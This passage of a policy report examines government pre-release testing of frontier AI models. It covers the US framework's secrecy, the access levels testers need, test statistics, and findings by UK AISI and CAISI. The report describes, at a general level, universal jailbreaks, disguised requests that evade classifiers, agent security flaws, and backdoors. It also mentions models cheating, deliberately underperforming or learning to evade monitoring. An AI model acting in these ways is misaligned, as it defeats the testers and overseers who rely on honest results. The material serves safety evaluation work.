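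In September, five weeks after the framework was complete, companies still did not know exactly how to approach the government or who would review a model. The framework also had no procedure for telling the public when an unreleased model caused harm. That gap had become hard to ignore after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A White House official told Axios that the government was still working with the industry to put the framework into practice.

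It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios asked Britain and the European Union in August, but the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The answer matters to UK AISI because most of the models it wants to see come from American developers, who now have a reason to ask Washington who may have early access.

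*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes one source as saying that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Developers that have federal contracts, or reason to fear the next directive, may feel that pressure strongly. That pressure doesn't apply to Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and the framework also excludes open models, which include their best-known systems.

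### What the government kept secret

The White House classified the benchmarks and the threshold. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that officials had not declared the framework itself classified but were not publishing it either. The executive order did not require them to classify or publish it. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that a document could be unclassified without the government wanting to broadcast it to everyone.

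There is a decent case for keeping the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which hacking techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. These reasons are much weaker for a document about who to contact, how long a review lasts and how officials must store a model, because publishing those rules would give attackers very little help.

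Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, criticized the framework in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected from the opposite side, telling Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors and would end up with something more burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

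Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. This seems the most damaging objection to a voluntary scheme, because a smaller developer can hardly consent to rules it has never seen, and the first dangerous model might not come from one of the companies that were briefed.

On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the text. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September, also seeking the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, set out the group's view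 that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them.

The first half of that claim overstates the order, which gives officials no power to stop a release. The second half is better supported, as the government's reply shows.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cyber policy at the White House, replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The letter came with an index describing each record, and the small news site Bot Mutiny summarised the index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal and noted that it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

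The index lists the framework as a seven-page Word document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. It also lists a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after the abandoned ceremony. The government identified this draft as its record on the legal authority for the framework and withheld it partly on grounds of lawyer-client privilege. The remaining 28 records are emails, and one letter from the Commerce Department, telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The government withheld these partly because the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

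Those messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving early customers for at least one covered model about five weeks before they finished the framework. The mention of customer lists suggests that a developer submits the names of its proposed customers and the government replies with the ones it has cleared. The government cannot veto a model's release, but in practice it seems to have a say in who gets the model first.

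The government cited Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, on national security, as one of its grounds for withholding the framework. That exemption protects only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August about unclassified documents. The government may have classified the framework afterwards, or the seven pages may contain some classified details. A judge could ask to see the document and decide, but Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the papers it reviewed in early November.

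In late September, Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord covers how companies supervise themselves, so it does not fill the gaps in the access framework.

### The NSA director's double role

The most developed criticism of the order's design came in October from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake in either step. Liu added that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether a company deserves to be one.

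The text of the order is slightly less clear than Liu suggests. Three agencies develop the benchmarks together, in consultation with several others. Under the same paragraph, they also determine the threshold for a covered model, but the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, those words give the director the power to set the threshold. Most readers, including BGR, think the director also has the final word on individual models. If so, the director has both powers, and the duty to consult colleagues is a fairly weak check because the director can overrule them.

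If the director wrongly decides that a model is covered, the developer gets a request that it may turn down. Wrongly deciding that a model is not covered is worse, because the government would not ask for early access under the order and the public would never know that the question had come up. CAISI might still test the model under its own agreements, which gives some protection, at least for models from the five companies that have signed.

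Liu proposed that the Pentagon bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what a partner does.

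The assessors would be independent of developers, which deals with one conflict of interest. They would be less independent of the NSA, because it is part of the Pentagon, which funds them. A laboratory that works for the Pentagon every year may hesitate to report that the NSA has set a threshold badly. Still, a second group of experts with access to the classified benchmarks would provide a stronger check than the order does now, and Liu's plan would not require the government to declassify anything. The administration does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly.

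### The terms side by side

The table is based on the public record. For the 2024 and May 2026 agreements, "not published" means the signed text may contain a term that outsiders cannot see.

| | Memoranda of August 2024 | Agreements of May 2026 | Executive Order 14409 and its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Major new models" from OpenAI and Anthropic; definition not published | Frontier models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; updated memoranda cover OpenAI and Anthropic | Models above a classified cyber threshold; according to leaks, closed models only |
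| Risks tested | Capabilities and safety risks in general | National security capabilities and risks | Cyber capabilities, for deciding coverage; according to leaks, national security risks more widely |
| Time | Before and after release; interval not published | Before and after release; interval not published | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no minimum |
| Testing body | US AI Safety Institute, with UK AISI helping on feedback | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | NSA director decides coverage; officials from several agencies review the model |
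| Secrecy | Texts not published | Texts not published; some tests in classified environments | Order public; benchmarks and threshold classified; framework withheld |
| Consequence of a bad result | Feedback on possible improvements; no known power to delay release | Information-sharing and voluntary improvements; no known power to delay release | None stated; the order authorises no licensing or preclearance |

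A developer with a new model that is good at hacking must now consider two American arrangements. It has an agreement with CAISI, which has done dozens of evaluations and wants to examine national security risks of every kind. It also has an invitation from a group of agencies that can decide whether the model is covered and which customers may have it early. No public document explains whether a review under one arrangement counts towards the other, or whether CAISI's testers can use the 30 days. Until the government publishes the framework, a developer can find out only by asking, and different offices may give different answers.

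## How much testers need to see, and for how long

The American agreements provide for access before release, but nothing on the public record sets a minimum testing period or lists everything testers may see. The length of testing and the extent of access largely determine what an institute can conclude. A few days with a finished chatbot may be enough to show that a safeguard fails, but that is far from enough to show that the model can't help someone build a weapon, because a low score may have causes other than a lack of ability.

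Deeper access helps rule out those causes, but it also exposes more of the developer's property. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the dangers of each kind of access after consulting 39 experts. The defence think tank RUSI published the paper, and Google supported the work. The paper deals with private evaluators, not government regulators, so its ratings are only a rough guide for an institute.

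### The finished product

Black-box access lets a tester send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its internals. In the simplest case, the tester gets the product as customers will, with every safeguard on. The tester can find out what an ordinary user could obtain and whether a determined user could bypass the refusals.

This is a poor way to measure ability because the safeguards hide it. Customer accounts also have rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these limits can leave testers with too few results for a statistically meaningful finding.

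Querying poses relatively little risk to the developer. Hurel and colleagues ranked it among the least dangerous kinds of access overall. They rated only one risk as high, that testers would find ways around the safeguards, but finding those is a large part of the tester's job. A dishonest tester could also collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model.

### A version that does not refuse

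A helpful-only model is a version without refusal training, which testers use to measure what a model can do. The AI Security Institute asks for this version, the version intended for release, and the ability to switch other safeguards on and off. It needs that ability because a separate filter could still block a helpful-only model's answers.

Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but its safeguarded version refuses nine requests in ten. If the refusals fall evenly across the tasks and the testers ask once for each, the safeguarded version would score 6% (0.6 × 0.1), while the helpful-only version, which does not refuse, would score 60%.

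The 6% correctly measures how often a user who asks once will get dangerous help that works, but it is a bad guide to what happens after a criminal finds a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusals) or steals the model. Even without a jailbreak or theft, if the model refuses at random each time, someone who makes ten requests for each task will get at least one answer for about 65% of tasks, and the success rate rises to about 39%.

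A careful tester would notice the refusals and count only the tasks the model attempted. But that leaves about ten of the 100 tasks, and succeeding at perhaps six of them is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. A model may also answer vaguely instead of refusing openly, and a marker could easily mistake that for ignorance.

The industry is less keen on this kind of access than the institute. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, wrote in 2025 that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" when outsiders run their own tests, and that a representative version with existing documentation may be enough. That position is reasonable for tests of safeguards, but the arithmetic above supports the institute's view for claims about ability.

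Developers have reason to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator, or anyone who stole an honest evaluator's password, could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyber-attack.

### Visible reasoning and fine-tuning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Ordinary users may see only a summary. The raw text helps testers work out whether a model failed a task because it lacked the knowledge, refused or deliberately underperformed.

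In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of the model cheating. The method works only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects how the model produced its answer, and testers cannot assume it does. For the developer, sharing raw reasoning adds to the outputs a competitor could use to copy the model.

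Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. It shows what the model could do if someone trained away its refusals or taught it a missing skill, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's ability than prompting does. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable when customers will be able to fine-tune the model or the developer plans to publish the weights.

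Hurel and colleagues rated the power to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the most dangerous kind of access. Someone with it could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Much of that danger disappears if the testers work on a separate copy that the developer later deletes. The remaining risk is that the testers' training examples leak, which could show other people how to strip out a model's refusals.

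Developers can also supply log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. On a multiple-choice question, one query might show that the model gave the right answer a 30% chance. A tester who saw only the chosen answers would have to ask the question dozens of times to estimate that. But an expert can sometimes use log-probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design.

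### Inside the model

White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and the gradients, which show how a change in the weights would alter an output. It helps testers look for abilities or behaviours that none of their prompts has triggered. A tester who only sends prompts might never find a backdoor, because none of the prompts may contain its trigger.

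Most of the evidence for these methods comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model, so its value there is plausible but largely unproven.

Some questions also require access to more than the model's internals. METR (2026) said that it might become more worried about future models if they misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to evade the developer's monitoring. It thinks ordinary pre-deployment testing cannot determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

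The developer's main fear is theft of the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not recall the copies. White-box testing, however, does not require sending the model to testers, as Meta did with the researchers.

A regulator with legal powers can demand access that a safety institute can only request. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, draft EU rules for official evaluations include access to weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that a company gives its own employees.

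### The developer's own results and documents

A company's internal test results help an institute judge its own work. If the company's staff got much higher scores from the same model, the institute's testers know that their elicitation is falling short. The AI Security Institute therefore wants to see those results and have regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best.

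The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, can show whether the model failed a task because it was told to refuse. Information about the training data indicates which dangerous subjects the model was trained on. A list of known weaknesses saves testers from spending their first week rediscovering them.

A company that won't share documents may be willing to make statements about them. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's work on GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about training and elicitation. These statements are much better than no information, but METR had to take them largely on trust. An institute in the same position should state in its report which facts it measured and which the company told it.

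Hurel and colleagues rated evaluation data as one of the safer things to share overall, but they rated the risk of harm from accidental exposure as high because the results can reveal a model's weak points. They were more worried about training data, which could help a rival reconstruct the model's abilities.

### Two proposed scales

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to fill the gap, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

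| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; versions from different points in training; helpful-only version; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt; the model's tools; broad description of training data; statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | Detailed methods of internal tests; technical settings of the deployed system | Full internal reports and transcripts; breakdown of training data; data used for safety training |
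| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

They considered AL2 already "clearly within reach" for developers. The time requirement is more demanding than it looks, because the minimum at their lowest level, 20 working days, is also the most they knew any company to have given outsiders.

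*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an outside check can justify. The levels apply to audits of whole companies, but they are also useful for judging a model test.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; raw reasoning; some documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
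| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that the designers did not foresee |

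They described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. At those prices, the American centre's entire $10 million budget would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits a year.

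The same appendix that describes current practice has a simpler table of access, with four categories:

- Black-box: sending inputs and analysing outputs.
- Grey-box: a partial view of the model at work, such as its reasoning, its log-probabilities or some of its activations.
- White-box: the full activations, weights and architecture.
- Outside-the-box: training data, source code, documents, helpful-only versions and custom fine-tuning.

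The labels differ from those of Charnock and colleagues, who count raw reasoning and helpful-only versions as black-box access, and fine-tuning as grey-box. Two parties could sign an agreement on "grey-box access" and sincerely disagree about whether it includes fine-tuning. An agreement is safer if it lists each type of access instead of using these labels.

### What evaluators usually receive

Both papers describe usual practice as well short of these proposals. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, with limited information that they can't verify and "days rather than weeks" to finish. Even UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators have the same access as the public. Those who get access before launch rarely get it more than a few weeks ahead, and they rarely if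 ever see training data, model internals or even basic documentation about training.

Government institutes get better access than most testers. Both papers report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes deeper access in some exercises, including details of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that the pilots for sharing models' raw reasoning tended to be narrow, with developers sharing a fixed set of examples although testers needed the reasoning behind every answer.

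Practice has changed since January. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This makes it harder for those four companies to argue that they cannot safely show raw reasoning to an outsider. However, the pilot assessed risks from AI agents the companies were using internally, so it doesn't show what access institutes get before a public release.

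Testers can also get less access in practice than they were granted. Brundage and colleagues list connections that fail only after hours of work, very low rate limits, and overloaded services that switch to a weaker model without warning. A tester who does not notice such a switch will report the weaker model's score as the stronger one's.

### Why a few days are not enough

Eliciting the upper limit of a model's ability may take several runs, with testers adjusting their prompts between them so that the model refuses less or understands the task better, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, also wants testers to record each change and its effect.

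Hurried elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final measurement, they may get prompts that work only on those tasks. The AI Security Institute avoids this by using separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing, so it has to prepare more tasks.

Charnock and colleagues concluded that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model work as an agent, or repeat failed runs. Instead, evaluators fall back on standard questions and obvious attacks. These may find a glaring flaw, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

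Some of the loss is statistical. In a second invented example, testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a finished product, and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

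If testers see no failures in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the developer halves the testing period and the testers manage only 150 attempts, the bound doubles to about 2%. Safeguards that fail in 1% of attempts would show no failures in 300 attempts about 5% of the time, and in 150 attempts about 22% of the time.

Even these figures make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The rule holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide far less information than 300 different attacks, and real attackers copy methods that have worked for others.

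Time also matters because developers keep changing the model. If the company in the example replaced its model halfway through testing, the first 150 attempts would have been on a version that wouldn't be released. The bound for the released version would be back to 2%, even though the testers had worked for the whole period. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change significantly within 20 working days, so starting earlier makes this problem worse.

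Finally, the findings have to arrive before the decision they are meant to inform. Even UK AISI's lightest tests take a week or two, including checking and reporting, so an institute that receives a model a week before launch may deliver its report on launch day. If it finds a serious weakness, the developer needs time to fix it, and the testers need more time to check the fix. Twenty working days of testing would use up nearly all of the American order's 30-day maximum, leaving little time for repairs.

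### Why developers set limits

The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and should show that they can protect it before they receive privileged access. It also says that providing access takes time and computing power, and that it is difficult to supply a version nearly identical to the one the company tested. Company staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and monitor the work, often when they are busiest with the release.

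The fear of leaks is a good reason to withhold weights, but it does little to explain short testing periods. Although longer access gives a thief somewhat more opportunity, a tester who can be trusted with a model for one week can probably be trusted with it for four, especially if the model never leaves the company's servers. Release schedules seem a more likely cause, because a developer that expects a rival to launch next month is worse off if it waits, even if the tests find nothing.

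Technical safeguards against leaks are at various stages of readiness. A developer can let testers examine some of a model's internals through a controlled connection, without handing over the weights, or invite them to work on its premises. It can give them accounts that expire automatically, and record everything they do. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could let an institute run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

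The developer and the institute each have to protect the other's secrets. An institute's questions may contain sensitive information about weapons, and they lose much of their value if a developer trains its next model on them. The AI Security Institute suggests guarantees that the company will not log the institute's tests. Matt Clifford assured MPs that companies would not train on testers' inputs, but Brundage and colleagues found that companies often declined to promise this in pilots that exposed a model's reasoning. An institute should therefore get the promise in writing.

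Standard terms and a single contact person at the company would reduce the burden on staff. The institute can also save time by preparing early. UK AISI writes and reviews its tests, and even drafts its report, before the model arrives so that it can start at once.

Testing is harder when the final version arrives late. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the final one, but it regards how similar the proxy must be as an unsolved question. A sensible compromise is to do the slow work on the proxy and repeat the most important tests on the final version. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the institute should not apply the proxy's results to the final version.

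Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. Log-probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer queries, and the developer's notes on elicitation help testers avoid false starts. Extra documents are less useful in a very short test because testers don't have time to read them. Examining the model's internals is also a better way to find a backdoor than reading any number of documents.

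### Minimum terms for each kind of claim

An institute should decide what claim it wants to make, then negotiate for the access that claim requires. It needs little access to show that a safeguard can fail, because one successful attack proves it, but it needs much more to offer reassurance. If the developer offers less access than the table lists, the institute can still accept, but it should narrow its claim to match. For example, it could accurately report, "We found no dangerous help in five days with the safeguards on," but readers should not take this to mean that the model is incapable of giving such help.

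The terms below combine the two January proposals with UK AISI's stated needs. The periods are minimums and do not include the developer's time for repairs.

| Claim | Version of the model | Other access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability, or a safeguard fails | Any version close to release | Queries; a secure way to report findings | A few days, ending early enough for a fix |
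| The safeguards resist misuse | Release version, with separate control of each safeguard | List of safeguards and known weaknesses; high rate limits; no blocking of testers' accounts | 20 working days, and a retest after any fix |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Helpful-only version, with filters off | Raw reasoning; tools; internal results; fine-tuning for a large advance or a model that customers can fine-tune | 20 working days |
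| The model is not hiding abilities or bad behaviour | Release version and several earlier ones | Raw reasoning; activations; information about training; records from internal monitoring | More than 20 working days |
| The developer's own tests support its conclusions | The version that the developer tested | Full methods and results; a sample of transcripts that the institute chooses | Long enough to rerun a sample of the tests |
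| The findings apply to the released model | Release version | Version identifiers; written notice of every change | A few days just before release, to repeat the main tests |

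## What the tests found and what developers changed

Government safety institutes have published reports on only a few of their tests. These reports and accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic show that developers have repaired safeguards after institutes broke them, in one case within a working day. There is much less evidence that a test has changed a developer's view of how dangerous its model is, and no public source links an institute's findings to a delayed or cancelled release.

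### How a test runs

Testers first choose a danger and work out how a model might contribute to it. For an attack on a power company, they might list the steps an attacker must complete and ask which a model could carry out or teach. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling. Ideally, testers would also decide in advance which scores should cause alarm, but in 2024 the institute had only begun to set such thresholds.

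Test tasks have to match the risk being assessed. If the concern is misuse by an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use harmless substitute tasks and ask specialists whether these measure the right skill. Testers also need a wide range of tasks. The institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

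When the model arrives, testers have to get the best out of it. In their joint technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes abbreviated their names, described four steps:

1. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might have held the model back.
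2. They adjusted the prompts and the test software to remove those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few bugs they had missed and wrote the report.

Staff had more trouble with OpenAI's o1. Faults remained after the full run, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

Many of the tests use the model as an agent. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out on an isolated virtual computer and includes the result in the next message. This continues until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. In the American hacking tests of o1, the limit was 100 messages, and the model had ten attempts at each challenge.

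The US institute counted a challenge as solved if at least one of the ten attempts worked, a measure called Pass@10. This suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has succeeded and can keep trying. o1 succeeded in 35% of single attempts, and its Pass@10 score was 45%. If its chance had been 35% on every challenge, it would have solved nearly 99% of them in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.65^10). The much smaller gain suggests that o1 could solve some challenges fairly reliably and had almost no chance on the rest.

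Testers then compare the model with others that the public already uses. A new model that is no better at hacking than one released months ago probably adds little danger. The comparison can be misleading if testers have tuned their prompts and software to only some of the models. In the Sonnet test, they tuned both to the two Sonnet versions, which made them less likely to underestimate the new model but may have exaggerated its lead.

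Finally, the testers report to the developer, which may fix what they found and ask them to check the fix. Government institutes rarely publish dates for these last steps, but SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, has. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Versions with all the release safeguards on had refused throughout testing, so OpenAI was strengthening a backup safeguard. SecureBio received near-final versions on 6 November and delivered its last report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

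The developer decides whether to release the model, usually under a policy it wrote. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a risk rating. In early 2025, the policy let OpenAI deploy only models whose risk it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*. An institute could therefore affect a release by giving the company evidence that changed the rating.

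### The tests of 2024

UK AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. Neither UK AISI nor the US institute appears to have published any scores from that test, and outsiders do not know what the testers found or whether Anthropic changed anything.

The first joint British and American test covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The second covered o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes gave each developer their findings before release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) both acknowledge the testing.

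The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. These scores are only of historical interest because current models are far more capable.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
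| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% (accounts differ) | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of the gaps are too small to mean much. On the 40 public challenges, Sonnet solved one fewer than the best comparison model, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error (how much a score might vary with a different choice of tasks) is about 7.5 points at that level. o1's lead of four challenges is somewhat better evidence of a real difference. It solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, and three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

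The two accounts of the o1 test disagree on one result. NIST's summary gives o1 36% on the British apprentice-level hacking challenges, ten points below the best comparison model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave it 46% in their technical report on o1, level with that model. One figure is presumably an error, and the 36% may have been copied from the Sonnet summary, which has the same figure. A reader of NIST's o1 summary alone would conclude that o1 was worse than existing models at this kind of hacking.

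The second exercise compared o1 with the four models from the Sonnet test, whose scores also changed between the two exercises. On the apprentice-level challenges, none of the four scored above 36% in the first exercise, but the best of them scored 46% in the second. The group's best score for general reasoning rose from 47% to 58%, and its best score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57% to 49%. Since the models were the same, the most likely explanation is that the testers had changed their tasks, software or scoring. A government that wants to track progress from one test to the next would need to rerun the old models every time, as the institutes did here.

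The US institute tested the models' biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most of them, but with specialised software it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models, and it also improved with specialised software. UK AISI ran its own biological tests on both models and withheld the findings.

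The tests of Sonnet's safeguards produced the result most obviously useful to a developer. The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. UK AISI added some of its own and found that testers could routinely get round the safeguards. NIST wrote that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Neither institute reported that Anthropic had fixed anything before the launch. These findings are less alarming because Sonnet's modest abilities limited the harm a jailbreak could enable.

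The institutes did not test o1's safeguards, and the version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. That version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

In both technical reports, the institutes stress that they had access for a limited time, covered a narrow set of dangers, and spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a human to do it. They expected users to find ways of improving the models' performance that the testers had missed. They also wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that either model was safe or appropriate for release. No one could therefore honestly cite these tests as government approval of the models or as a government warning against them.

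### The safeguard work of 2025

The joint tests of 2024 were one-time exercises, each tied to a launch. In 2025 the institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards for months at a time, and most of the documented fixes came from this work.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In the longer one, UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued after the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5.

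OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It also let the testers switch off some protections and stopped its systems from banning their accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testing would start again.

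UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many dangerous requests. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product itself, and others led it to correct its policy enforcement or retrain its classifiers (the models that detect dangerous content). OpenAI did not publish how many reports led to a complete fix or how long the fixes took, so the weekly meetings are the only indication of how quickly it made them.

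VentureBeat reported that red teams had found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent. The article discussed work by both UK AISI and a network of researchers recruited by OpenAI. Some of the seven may already be among UK AISI's reports, so adding them to the dozen could count them twice.

In the second project, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand how the product worked, but they attacked it after release. They found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, the fastest repair on record.

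According to OpenAI, CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker but changed its mind after further analysis. CyberScoop attributed the initial doubt to OpenAI's engineers instead. OpenAI's first-hand account is probably more reliable, but in either version someone would have dismissed the flaws if the work had ended a little earlier.

Anthropic's work with both institutes focused on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company provided safeguard prototypes, models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, design documents, known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. The teams were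 in touch every day at critical stages.

Anthropic gave five examples of what the testers found or built, without a total count or any repair times:

- Misleading instructions in a prompt could fool early classifiers. Anthropic patched this.
- A universal jailbreak escaped the usual detection methods. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.
- Testers could disguise harmful requests. Anthropic improved its detection of them.
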